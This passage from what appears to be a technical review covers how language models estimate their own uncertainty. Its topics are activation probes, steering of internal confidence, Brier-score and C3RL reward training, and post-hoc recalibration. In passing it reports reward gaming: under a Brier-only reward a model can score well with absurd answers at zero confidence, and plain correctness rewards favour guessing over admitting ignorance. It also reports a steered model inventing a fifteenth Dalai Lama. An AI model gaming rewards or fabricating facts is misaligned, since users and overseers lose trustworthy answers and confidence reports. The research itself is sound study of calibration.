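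The correction was specific to the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one wording to another whose margins were about two standard deviations away, accuracy was only 63% to 75%. With arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. No threshold can correct that. A Platt map with a negative slope could, but the operator would need labels for that prompt to know that the slope should be negative.

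The activations contain some information that the model's answers don't reflect. Qwen3-4B judged 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrongly, and a probe trained on other logical structures got 52 of those right. The probe also got about 30 wrong that the model had judged correctly, so accuracy rose only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

In theory, activations are at least as informative as the output, because the model computes its output from them. A fitted probe can still do worse than the output, as it did for Qwen2.5-Coder, because it uses a single layer and must learn thousands of weights from a limited number of marked answers.

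All the output scores in the table come from token probabilities. Stated confidence seems to lose much more information. Alves and Vermeersch's probe, for example, ranked answers well where stated confidence did little better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than rescaled token probabilities in all four models they tested, and that the correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence. If so, stated confidence isn't just a noisy copy of the information that a probe finds.

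### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, while an output score uses no labels. With that many labels, the probe can learn any pattern that tends to accompany right answers, including patterns visible without access to the model.

A probe can pick up the form of an answer rather than its correctness. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format. For Qwen3-4B, with careful marking, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. When a keyword match decided which answers were correct instead, the marks depended on the wording, and the probe appeared to find an internal signal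 that was partly a product of the marking.

A probe may also be detecting plausibility, because a false conclusion in the logic test can sound odd whatever the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when they were present, so a large part of the signal did not depend on logical deduction. The exception was false conclusions made by swapping the roles of two things in a true conclusion, which kept the words the same. For these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

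A probe may also learn only which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when compared across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. *LUMOS* has a similar advantage because every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

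In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other models as the control. They trained one probe on a model's own activations at the end of the question, and others on different models' activations for the same question. Each probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. If the first model's activations contain private information about its own success, the probe trained on them should outperform the others.

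On full sets of factual questions, probes trained on a model's own activations mostly predicted its success no better than probes trained on other models' activations. Across four models and three question sets, the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best other probe ranged from −0.014 to +0.021. Only Gemma-2-9B's own probe had a reliable advantage. Gemma's activations were also unusually good at predicting other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

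Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference between their probes. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe trained to predict one model's success could also predict the other's. They therefore retested the probes, without retraining them, on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own probe usually predicted better, by up to 0.034 averaged over layers and up to 0.081 at the best layer. In mathematics it had no consistent advantage, and on one set of school problems the other models' probes were often much better.

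This is evidence of a small amount of private information about factual recall. The published figures imply that even at the best layer, a model's own probe had an AUROC between about 0.53 and 0.61 on these questions. The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because on questions where the models disagree, any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction. The advantage of a model's own probe nearly disappears on the full mix of questions that an operator has to handle. However, these probes used only activations from the question, so they can't show what a model's activations contain once it has written an answer.

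When a model attempts each problem several times, all the attempts at a given problem should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can base its predictions on how often the model solved that problem in the training data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) holds out whole problems for this reason. It also fits a classifier to features of the visible text and measures how much the probe's score adds to it, using the same labels for both. The probe should also be tested on a different dataset, since *Not One Belief* notes that signals of truthfulness have generalised poorly from one dataset to another.

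### Training a probe without hard questions

Poor transfer is a serious problem if the only labeled questions are easy. A strong model answers nearly all of them correctly, so the probe has few errors to learn from and tends to assign high confidence to every answer. Hager and colleagues expect this problem to become more common as models approach perfect scores on existing benchmarks. They propose damaging the model so that it makes mistakes on easy questions, training the probe on the damaged version, and using it on the original.

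They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The training set consisted of 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, all of which a smaller Llama model had answered correctly. Each of the three models got over 90% of them right. Hager and colleagues damaged the models in two ways:

- **Dropout** randomly switches off part of the computation in the attention layers, which adds noise and lowers accuracy.
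- **Unlearning** trains the model in the wrong direction. It raises the loss on about 11,700 science questions in small steps, and stops early so that the rest of the model changes as little as possible.

Too little damage leaves the probe with nothing to learn, and too much makes the damaged model's activations unlike the original's. Hager and colleagues chose the setting without using hard questions, by picking the one at which the probe's scores on easy questions varied most. They used a separate set of hard questions only to check this rule, and for Llama, a wider spread went with a lower Brier score on those questions.

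The final tests used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the science subjects of MMLU-Pro. The table shows results for probes at the end of the answer. The first figure in each pair is for the baseline probe, trained on the undamaged model, and the second is for a probe trained with dropout. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score from always predicting the model's accuracy on the test.

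| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.685 / 0.624 | 0.551 / 0.179 | 0.494 / 0.227 | 0.186 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.591 / 0.574 | 0.399 / 0.237 | 0.396 / 0.292 | 0.247 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GPQA | 32.3% | 0.486 / 0.529 | 0.610 / 0.533 | 0.598 / 0.531 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.455 / 0.100 | 0.423 / 0.219 | 0.232 |
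| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.683 / 0.655 | 0.261 / 0.086 | 0.265 / 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 52.6% | 0.732 / 0.694 | 0.406 / 0.274 | 0.387 / 0.301 | 0.249 |

When the probes at the end of the question are included, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases and unlearning improved it in 10. Nearly all of the gain was in calibration. The average ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.26 with dropout and 0.31 with unlearning, while the average AUROC was 0.59 for both the baseline and dropout and 0.57 for unlearning. Hager and colleagues compare their method to post-hoc calibration that doesn't need calibration data.

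A baseline probe trained almost entirely on right answers still ranked answers to the much harder MMLU-Pro questions with an AUROC of about 0.7, although its scores were far too high. Ordinary recalibration would have helped, because the ranking was still informative and the scale of the scores needed correcting.

The improved probes were still badly calibrated. Of the 24 trained with dropout or unlearning, only three had a lower Brier score than the constant prediction. An operator with no hard questions can't know what that constant should be, so the method is still useful in the situation it was designed for. But a modest number of labelled hard questions would probably improve calibration more than either dropout or unlearning.

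Dropout also worsened calibration on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, where it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in five of six cases. For Llama, the ECE at the end of the answer rose from 0.054 to 0.199. Unlearning usually did less harm.

How useful a probe is depends on the kind of model failure it is trained on. Hager and colleagues also trained probes on questions that nobody could answer, such as how a coin had just landed. With this training, the AUROC at the end of the answer dropped from 0.741 to 0.559 for Llama on MMLU-Pro. A probe that detects unanswerable questions evidently doesn't detect answerable ones that the model gets wrong. The study didn't compare the probes with output scores, so it doesn't show whether token probabilities would have ranked the hard answers just as well.

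### Changing the confidence inside a model

A probe can detect information that plays no part in what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their internal confidence by altering the activations, a technique called activation steering. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four options and a fifth for abstaining. The experiment had three steps:

1. From questions the model had answered correctly, select 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak.
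2. Subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The difference is a direction that should represent higher confidence.
3. On 500 other questions, add this direction to the activations at one layer, or subtract it, at several strengths.

Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions. At the greatest steering strength, averaged over layers 30 to 40, subtracting the direction raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. The questions were the same and only the activations changed, so this is more than a correlation.

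It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues selected the two groups by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the direction may partly represent willingness to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect on abstention came from a shift in probability between the answers and the abstention option (71% after controlling for question difficulty), and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a decision. But the model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so a shift in probability is bound to explain much of the change in abstention.

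Steering adds the same direction to the model's activations for every question, so it works much like moving a threshold. When steering reduced the share of questions answered from 93% to about a third, accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. The internal signal affected whether the model answered, but it was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The probe results in the same study are consistent with this. Just before the answer, Gemma's activations explained 58% of the variance in its rescaled probability and 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. Each score reflected information in the activations that the other didn't. But a probe for correctness at that point had an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information it added to the two scores didn't help predict when the model would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence, not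 privileged access to correctness, drives the decision to abstain.

GPT-4o may have made poor use of the information in its token probabilities, which had a reported AUROC of 0.90 after rescaling. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If the scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed, keeping the same share of answers by highest token probability would give an accuracy of about 94%. Either GPT-4o's own abstentions were a much worse filter than its token probabilities, or the reported AUROC is too high.

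Telling a model what threshold to use doesn't solve this. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated percentage. When its rescaled confidence was 80%, it already abstained half of the time at an instructed threshold of about 46%.

### How much is unexpressed and how much is absent

Whether post-hoc calibration can compensate for a weak uncertainty signal depends on which output score the operator starts from. Stated confidence can omit most of the information a probe finds, while token probabilities usually omit much less. In the logic test with Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUROC was 0.464 above chance and the margin's was 0.387, so the margin captured about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance. With Qwen3-8B, it captured 98%.

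The share may be smaller where a model has only partly worked out the answer. On the short grid paths, the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. Factual recall may be another exception. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), cited by Villuri and colleagues, scored candidate answers to factual questions from activations and from token probabilities and found a relative gap of 40%.

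In other cases the information seems to be absent. On the longer grid paths, neither the margin nor the probe did much better than chance, probably because the model couldn't follow that many moves without writing them down. Ashuach and colleagues describe a finding by Chi and colleagues that is more worrying for factual questions. When a model gives a false answer because it retrieved the wrong knowledge, its activations look the same as when it is right. In that case, neither a probe nor a calibrator that used the activations as an extra input could identify the error.

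A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since probing another layer or token, or using a more flexible classifier, might have succeeded. Nearly all of these results also come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations.

Even a good probe, such as Alves and Vermeersch's, needs recalibration. A common cause of miscalibration is the mix of right and wrong answers in training. *LUMOS* uses equal numbers of each, and Ashuach and colleagues weight the two groups equally, so a score of 0.5 from such a probe means a 50% chance that the answer is right only if the model is right half of the time. For a model that is right 80% of the time, recalibration has to multiply the odds by four, which turns 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of log 4. The offset will be different on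 harder questions, as the overconfident baseline probes of Hager and colleagues show.

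## Experiments that train or alter the model

A probe can only read information that the model already computes. Researchers have also tried to improve the uncertainty signal, either by training the model to report its confidence or by changing its activations while it runs. Both methods take much more work than fitting a calibration map. To justify that work, the altered model should still beat the original after both are recalibrated.

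Many papers compare their trained model only with the original model before recalibration. Platt scaling, which fits just two parameters, removed most of the ECE in Shen's experiments, so a trained model's low ECE may be no better than recalibrating the original would have achieved. A higher AUROC, or a lower Brier score than the recalibrated original, is better evidence that training improved the uncertainty signal. These comparisons still need some care, because training also changes the answers, so the two models are scored on different sets of right and wrong answers.

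### Why rewarding correctness leaves confidence alone

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In the usual form, called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of q, whatever confidence the model states. A right answer marked 10% gets the same reward as one marked 99%, so training on this reward doesn't push the stated confidence towards q. The model also does better by guessing than by saying "I don't know", since a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets 0.01 on average and "I don't know" gets 0.

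In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train two small models, Qwen2.5VL-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on about 106,000 questions in mathematics, science and logic. They tested the models on held-out questions of the same kind and on two exam-style sets, AGIEval and MMLU. RLVR raised Qwen's average accuracy from 54.9% to 65.3%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.55. Llama's accuracy rose by five points, while its expected calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.276 to 0.380.

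### Adding a Brier-score term

The remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence c. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

R = Y − (c − Y)².

The first term pays for correctness and the second subtracts the squared error of the confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², so the expected reward is

E[R] = q · (2c − c²) − (1 − q) · c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

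Only the last term contains c, and it is zero when c = q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.45 and stating 1.0 earns 0.40. A model that states c = q earns q² on average, which rises with q, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the correctness term, the expected reward under the best report would be −q(1 − q). This is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving absurd answers with a confidence of 0. Yang and colleagues' tests of SaySelf, which they describe as rewarding only the Brier score, suggest that this risk is real. Llama's average accuracy fell from 43.9% to 23.3%, while its ECE of 0.081 was the lowest of any method.

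The combined reward has its own weakness on hard questions, because it rewards the model less for improving answers with low stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1.8 more at 0.9.

A model can also gain much of the reward by matching its average confidence to its accuracy. If it is right 35% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.87, lowering every confidence to 0.35 raises the average reward by 0.27, even though a constant score can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. So a rising reward during training doesn't show that the model has become better at recognising its errors.

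### RLCR and C3RL

Damani and colleagues proposed the combination of correctness and Brier score in 2025 under the name RLCR. Yang and colleagues ran RLCR themselves as a baseline for their own method, C3RL, whose reward has three parts:

- **Correctness.** A right answer earns 1.
- **Calibration.** The model states a confidence from 1 to 10. It earns a bonus β if the answer is right and the number is above 5, or if the answer is wrong and the number is 5 or lower. Otherwise it loses β.
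- **Reference accuracy.** Before training, the original model attempts every question ten times. The trained model earns a bonus for solving a question that the original always missed, and pays a penalty for missing one that the original always solved.

The table shows averages over the three text sets. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE, in that order.

| Method | Qwen2.5VL-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
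|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9% / 0.554 / 0.337 | 43.9% / 0.569 / 0.276 |
| Majority vote of ten samples, no training | 59.2% / 0.744 / 0.146 | 43.1% / 0.721 / 0.200 |
| RLVR | 65.3% / 0.550 / 0.300 | 48.9% / 0.549 / 0.380 |
| RLCR | 64.4% / 0.674 / 0.163 | 46.7% / 0.709 / 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% / 0.696 / 0.107 | 50.1% / 0.691 / 0.159 |

C3RL is more accurate and better calibrated than RLCR on Qwen. On Llama, C3RL is still more accurate, but RLCR has the better AUROC and ECE. Yang and colleagues present C3RL as better in both respects, which is true for Qwen but not for Llama.

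C3RL's calibration reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward is β(2q − 1) for stating a number above 5 and β(1 − 2q) for stating a lower one, so the model should go above 5 whenever q exceeds one half. A 6 and a 10 earn the same reward. The reward therefore encourages the model to separate likely from unlikely answers, but not to make finer distinctions or to put the numbers on the right scale.

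Yang and colleagues don't include recalibrated versions of the original models among their baselines, so their ECE results don't establish whether training was necessary. Any increasing map would leave the original models' AUROC at 0.554 and 0.569, so the advantage of 0.12 to 0.14 for both RLCR and C3RL would survive ordinary recalibration. However, a majority vote over ten samples from the original models gave a higher AUROC than either trained model. This suggests that training mainly added to the stated confidence information that is also present in the agreement among samples. The trained models need only one response to provide it.

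### A before-and-after comparison

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a different team from the one that popularised temperature scaling, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on factual questions. Their reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the same as the combined reward above. They report these results:

| | Before training | After training |
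|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Log-loss of the confidence | 4.987 | 0.498 |

(The ECE before training can't be right if all the figures come from the same answers, because it is below the gap of 0.52 between average confidence and accuracy.)

The Brier score fell by 0.338, but recalibration could have achieved most of that drop without training. Giving every answer from the original model a score of 0.345, the model's accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.345 × 0.655, or 0.226. The best possible recalibration map would do at least as well, so the trained model's advantage over a perfectly recalibrated original is at most 0.06.

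Some of that advantage is probably real. Guo and colleagues also had the models answer each question several times and correlated the stated confidence with the share of attempts that were right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Multiplying the original scores by a constant or shifting them couldn't have produced this increase.

They also compared the trained model with several alternatives on five sets of factual questions. The last column gives the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5.

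| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| One fitted temperature | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on graded confidence targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier term | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

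Guo and colleagues conclude that rescaling can't explain the gains. Their comparison is fairer than one with the raw model alone, but their calibrators suit this case poorly. The original model is usually wrong but its confidence scores are high, so correcting them requires the offset in Platt scaling, which could have moved most of them below 0.5. The last column therefore measures scale more than discrimination.

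They didn't recalibrate the trained model either, though their results on individual question sets show that recalibration would have helped. On TriviaQA, the model was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was about 0.48. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, it was right 28% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.44. Its ECE was 0.21 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. Training had fitted the model's confidence scale to the mixture of questions better than to the individual sets.

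Guo and colleagues also compared activations before and after training, at the position where the model writes its confidence. The geometry of the activations hardly changed in any layer. They infer that the original model already had some internal structure related to confidence and that training taught it to express this structure more faithfully. Their inference fits the evidence from probes, although similar geometry doesn't prove that the original and trained models use the same information.

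The same study trained a second model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the chance of being right, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), which means q is below about 57%. The marker therefore acts as a two-level confidence score with a threshold set by the reward.

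Training made the model use the marker more often, but it may not have made the marker much better at separating wrong responses from right ones. Averaged over six question sets, the trained model used the marker in about 82% of its wrong responses and 36% of its right ones. The original model, prompted to use the same marker, did so in 46% and 3%. If the marker is treated as a two-level score, these rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.73 for the trained model and 0.71 for the original. The original model also left out the final answer in 41% of its responses, so its marker may partly have identified unfinished responses rather than doubtful facts.

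### Recalibrated scores as a training target

A Brier reward learns from single outcomes, each of them right or wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead used recalibration to produce a probability for the model to imitate. Their method has three stages:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and convert them into embeddings. Compute the von Neumann entropy of the matrix of similarities between them, H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues after normalisation. The entropy is low when the answers are alike and high when they differ.
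2. Fit a Platt map on held-out questions with known answers. It converts the entropy into a probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. Train the model by reinforcement learning to write a number close to that probability. The reward is 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|), where u is the stated uncertainty and t the target, so errors smaller than 0.05 go unpunished.

This reward would not work without the second stage. If the target were the outcome itself, 0 or 1, the expected absolute error would be linear in u, and the best report would nearly always be 0 or 1. Absolute error avoids this problem here because the target is already a probability.

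The Platt map sets the scale of the target but can't improve its ranking, so the model learns to reproduce entropy's ranking. Because the target depends only on the question, the model can't learn from it to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Jenane and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They then tested transfer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

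| Method | Trivia, ECE | Trivia, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | GSM8K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Original, asked to reflect first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Trained on recalibrated entropy | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The second row is the fair baseline because both trained models also reflect before they give a number. On GSM8K, prompting the model to reflect first accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in AUROC.

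Jenane and colleagues conclude that their reward is better than the Brier reward. The model trained with it has clearly lower ECE on both sets, but the Brier-trained model ranks answers slightly better on both. They didn't recalibrate the Brier-trained model or the original. Doing so might have removed much of the ECE advantage on the trivia questions, where labels were available. The low ECE on GSM8K is more valuable, since an operator may have no labels for a new task, but it comes from one model and one test of transfer.

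The training didn't reduce accuracy, because the engineer leaves the trained component off until the model has answered. This is possible because the component is a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier.

### Steering, LoRA and DART

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested whether making a model more sensitive to ambiguous wording improves its calibration. Unlike the studies above, theirs applied the same calibrators to the original and the altered models.

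They began with 1,133 pairs, each made up of an ambiguous sentence and a rewrite with a single meaning. For example, "John and Anna are married" becomes "John and Anna are married to each other". They sorted the pairs by four kinds of ambiguity, ran each model on both sentences, and subtracted the average activations for the clear sentences from those for the ambiguous ones. This gave one direction per kind of ambiguity at every layer. They kept the layer where adding the direction changed the model's judgement most for ambiguous sentences and least for clear ones.

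They used the directions for steering, as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence, and for a training method of their own. This method, DART, is a form of LoRA fine-tuning that discourages changes to the activations outside the space spanned by the four directions. For each training question the loss is

(1 − λ) · (task loss) + λ · ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖².

Here h₀ and h are the activations before and during training, P projects onto the ambiguity directions, and λ is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer. The loss mostly teaches the task when λ is low and mostly restricts how the activations may change when λ is high. The factor (1 − λ) could reduce overconfidence by itself, because it weakens the pressure to raise probabilities that are already high. To control for this, Nikas and colleagues also ran DART with random directions.

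The study covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Phi families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Its main measures are a smoothed ECE and AUC-EURO, which compares how useful decisions based on the scores are with how useful an ideal decision-maker's would be. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one reading. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers. Higher is better for both F1 and AUC-EURO.

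| Method | Smoothed ECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA alone | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the ambiguity directions lowered the calibration error further, but AUC-EURO rose by only 0.001, and the answers overlapped less with the references. On this dataset, the directions seem to have helped mainly by correcting the scale of the uncertainty scores, which post-hoc calibration can also do.

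Steering was weaker. It lowered F1, and its calibration gains varied between models and question sets. For Llama-3.3-70B with token-probability confidence, the best settings used a different kind of ambiguity on each of the three question sets, always at the greatest strength tested, where the added vector was twice as long as the typical activation. The ambiguity directions beat most of 20 random directions in some settings, but not consistently.

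A model can also express more doubt without assessing its answer any better. In one example, a steered model asked for the current Dalai Lama's birth year called the question slightly ambiguous, invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965, and lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 on a five-point scale. The model correctly answered 1935 both with and without steering.

In an appendix, Nikas and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to the scores of the original, steered, LoRA and DART models. All four calibrators greatly reduced the original model's calibration error. LoRA and DART still often had a higher AUC-EURO than the original under the same calibrator. The pattern was similar in all seven models when confidence was taken from token probabilities. Steering kept its advantage only in Llama-3.3-70B. In the other six models, recalibrating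 the unsteered scores was enough to match steering.

Steering may mostly shift the model's confidence up or down, much as it moved the threshold for abstaining in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to individual questions, so it can add or expose information about correctness. It can also improve the answers, which makes decisions more useful even if the confidence signal doesn't improve. The comparison with the recalibrated original model doesn't separate better answers from a better confidence signal. The significance tests also compare each method with the original model rather than comparing DART against LoRA, so they don't establish that the ambiguity directions add anything once the confidence scale is right.

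### Refine, then calibrate

If a model will be recalibrated after training, training can ignore the scale of its confidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to deciding when to stop training. Engineers usually keep the model version with the lowest loss on held-out data. That loss combines calibration error and refinement loss, which don't reach their minimums at the same time. Late in training, a network may still be getting better at telling cases apart (lower refinement loss) while it becomes increasingly overconfident (higher calibration error), so the total loss rises.

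Their rule removes the calibration part before comparing versions:

1. After each pass through the training data, fit a temperature on the held-out set.
2. Record the loss that remains after temperature scaling, as an estimate of the refinement loss.
3. Keep the version for which this remaining loss is lowest.
4. Recalibrate that version.

Suppose the held-out loss is 0.50 after ten training passes and 0.55 after twenty, but temperature scaling would reduce these to 0.48 and 0.44. The usual rule compares the losses before scaling, so it keeps the earlier version and ends with a loss of 0.48, whereas the new rule compares them after scaling and keeps the later version, with a loss of 0.44.

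Berta and colleagues use a simple model to show why calibration error and refinement loss can reach their minimums at different points in training. The model has two classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means and the same spread, and a classifier that computes σ(w·x). The direction of the weight vector w determines how well the classifier ranks cases, and the vector's length determines how confident the scores are. If the two classes are equally common and their means lie symmetrically around zero, temperature scaling, which rescales w, can make the classifier perfectly calibrated without changing its refinement loss. Training need not reach the best direction and the best length at the same time.

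The experiments compared the usual stopping rule with stopping at the lowest refinement loss, on image classifiers and tabular data. Temperature scaling followed both rules, so the comparison was fair. The new rule gave a lower final loss on the image sets and on most of the 65 tabular sets with at least 10,000 rows. Results on smaller sets were noisier. Stopping at the highest accuracy was less reliable, because accuracy ignores how well the scores separate cases away from the decision boundary.

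None of these experiments used language models. The rule should also work for fine-tuning for confidence, because it needs only a saved version of the model and held-out labels at each step. But fitting a single temperature may give a poor estimate of the refinement loss when a model also needs an offset, as many language models that state their confidence do.

### Fine-tuning and recalibration with few labels

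Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, found the same conflict in language models. They adapted Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B to five text-classification tasks, which ranged from judging the sentiment of film reviews to sorting banking queries into 77 types. With Llama, LoRA fine-tuning until the training loss stopped falling gave the lowest error rates but overconfident probabilities. Stopping early improved the probabilities but often made the decisions slightly worse.

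Recalibration can resolve the conflict, but it competes with fine-tuning for the same labels. A map fitted on the examples used for fine-tuning does almost nothing, because the model's probabilities already match those examples. Setting some labels aside for the map leaves fewer for the model. Estienne and colleagues avoid both problems by fine-tuning twice. With 100 labelled texts, the procedure would be:

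1. Fine-tune the model on 70 texts.
2. Use the other 30 to fit a calibration map for this model.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on all 100.
4. Apply the map from the second step to the new model.

This assumes that the two fine-tuned models are overconfident to a similar degree. Estienne and colleagues report that combining fine-tuning with recalibration matched or beat either method alone in every case they tested, on both error rate and cross-entropy (the average log-loss over the classes). Part of the combination's lower cross-entropy compared with recalibration alone comes from choosing the right class more often.

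Recalibration alone sometimes worked surprisingly well. The original Llama's probabilities were so poor that, on four of the five tasks, always reporting the overall class frequencies would have given a better cross-entropy. Temperature scaling was often ineffective, but a map with a single slope and a separate offset for each class did much better and sometimes approached fine-tuning. With the smallest sets of labels, recalibration sometimes gave better probabilities than fine-tuning. The offsets correct a model's bias toward certain class names and can change the predicted class, which a map applied to a single confidence score can't do.

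### What training costs

Fine-tuning on confidence targets tends to make answers less accurate. Guo and colleagues' model lost two to three points of exact-match accuracy. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on how often it had solved each question in ten attempts, the AUROC rose to 0.726, higher than with RLCR or C3RL, but average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.1%. Methods that combine confidence with a correctness reward avoid most of this loss, as does a separate adapter that runs after the model answers.

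**Compute.** C3RL requires more than a million sampled answers to label its training questions before reinforcement learning begins. Training a seven-billion-parameter model took Jenane and colleagues 10 to 14 hours on one high-end GPU. Fitting a Platt map takes only a few hundred labelled answers. Training may still save compute in the long run if it replaces repeated sampling.

**Access.** All the methods in this section need the model's weights or activations, so an operator can't use them with a commercial service that returns only text. When the developer releases a new model, an operator with access has to repeat the training, not just refit a calibration map.

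**Transfer.** RLCR raised the AUROC of Yang and colleagues' Qwen model by 0.22 on questions like those in training, by 0.12 on AGIEval and by only 0.02 on MMLU. Llama kept more of the gain, improving by 0.08 on MMLU. Ranking and scale can also transfer differently. When asked to reflect, Jenane and colleagues' Brier-trained model ranked answers to mathematics problems better than the original did, but its ECE was 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the original. Its stated confidence on mathematics was therefore more misleading than before training, although a new calibration map fitted on mathematics problems could have corrected the scale and kept the better ranking.

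## Tests in deferral, review and changed conditions

In selective prediction, the best threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right, a wrong action costs Cₑ and a human review costs Cᵣ. Acting costs (1 − q)·Cₑ on average, so it is cheaper than a review when

q > 1 − Cᵣ / Cₑ.

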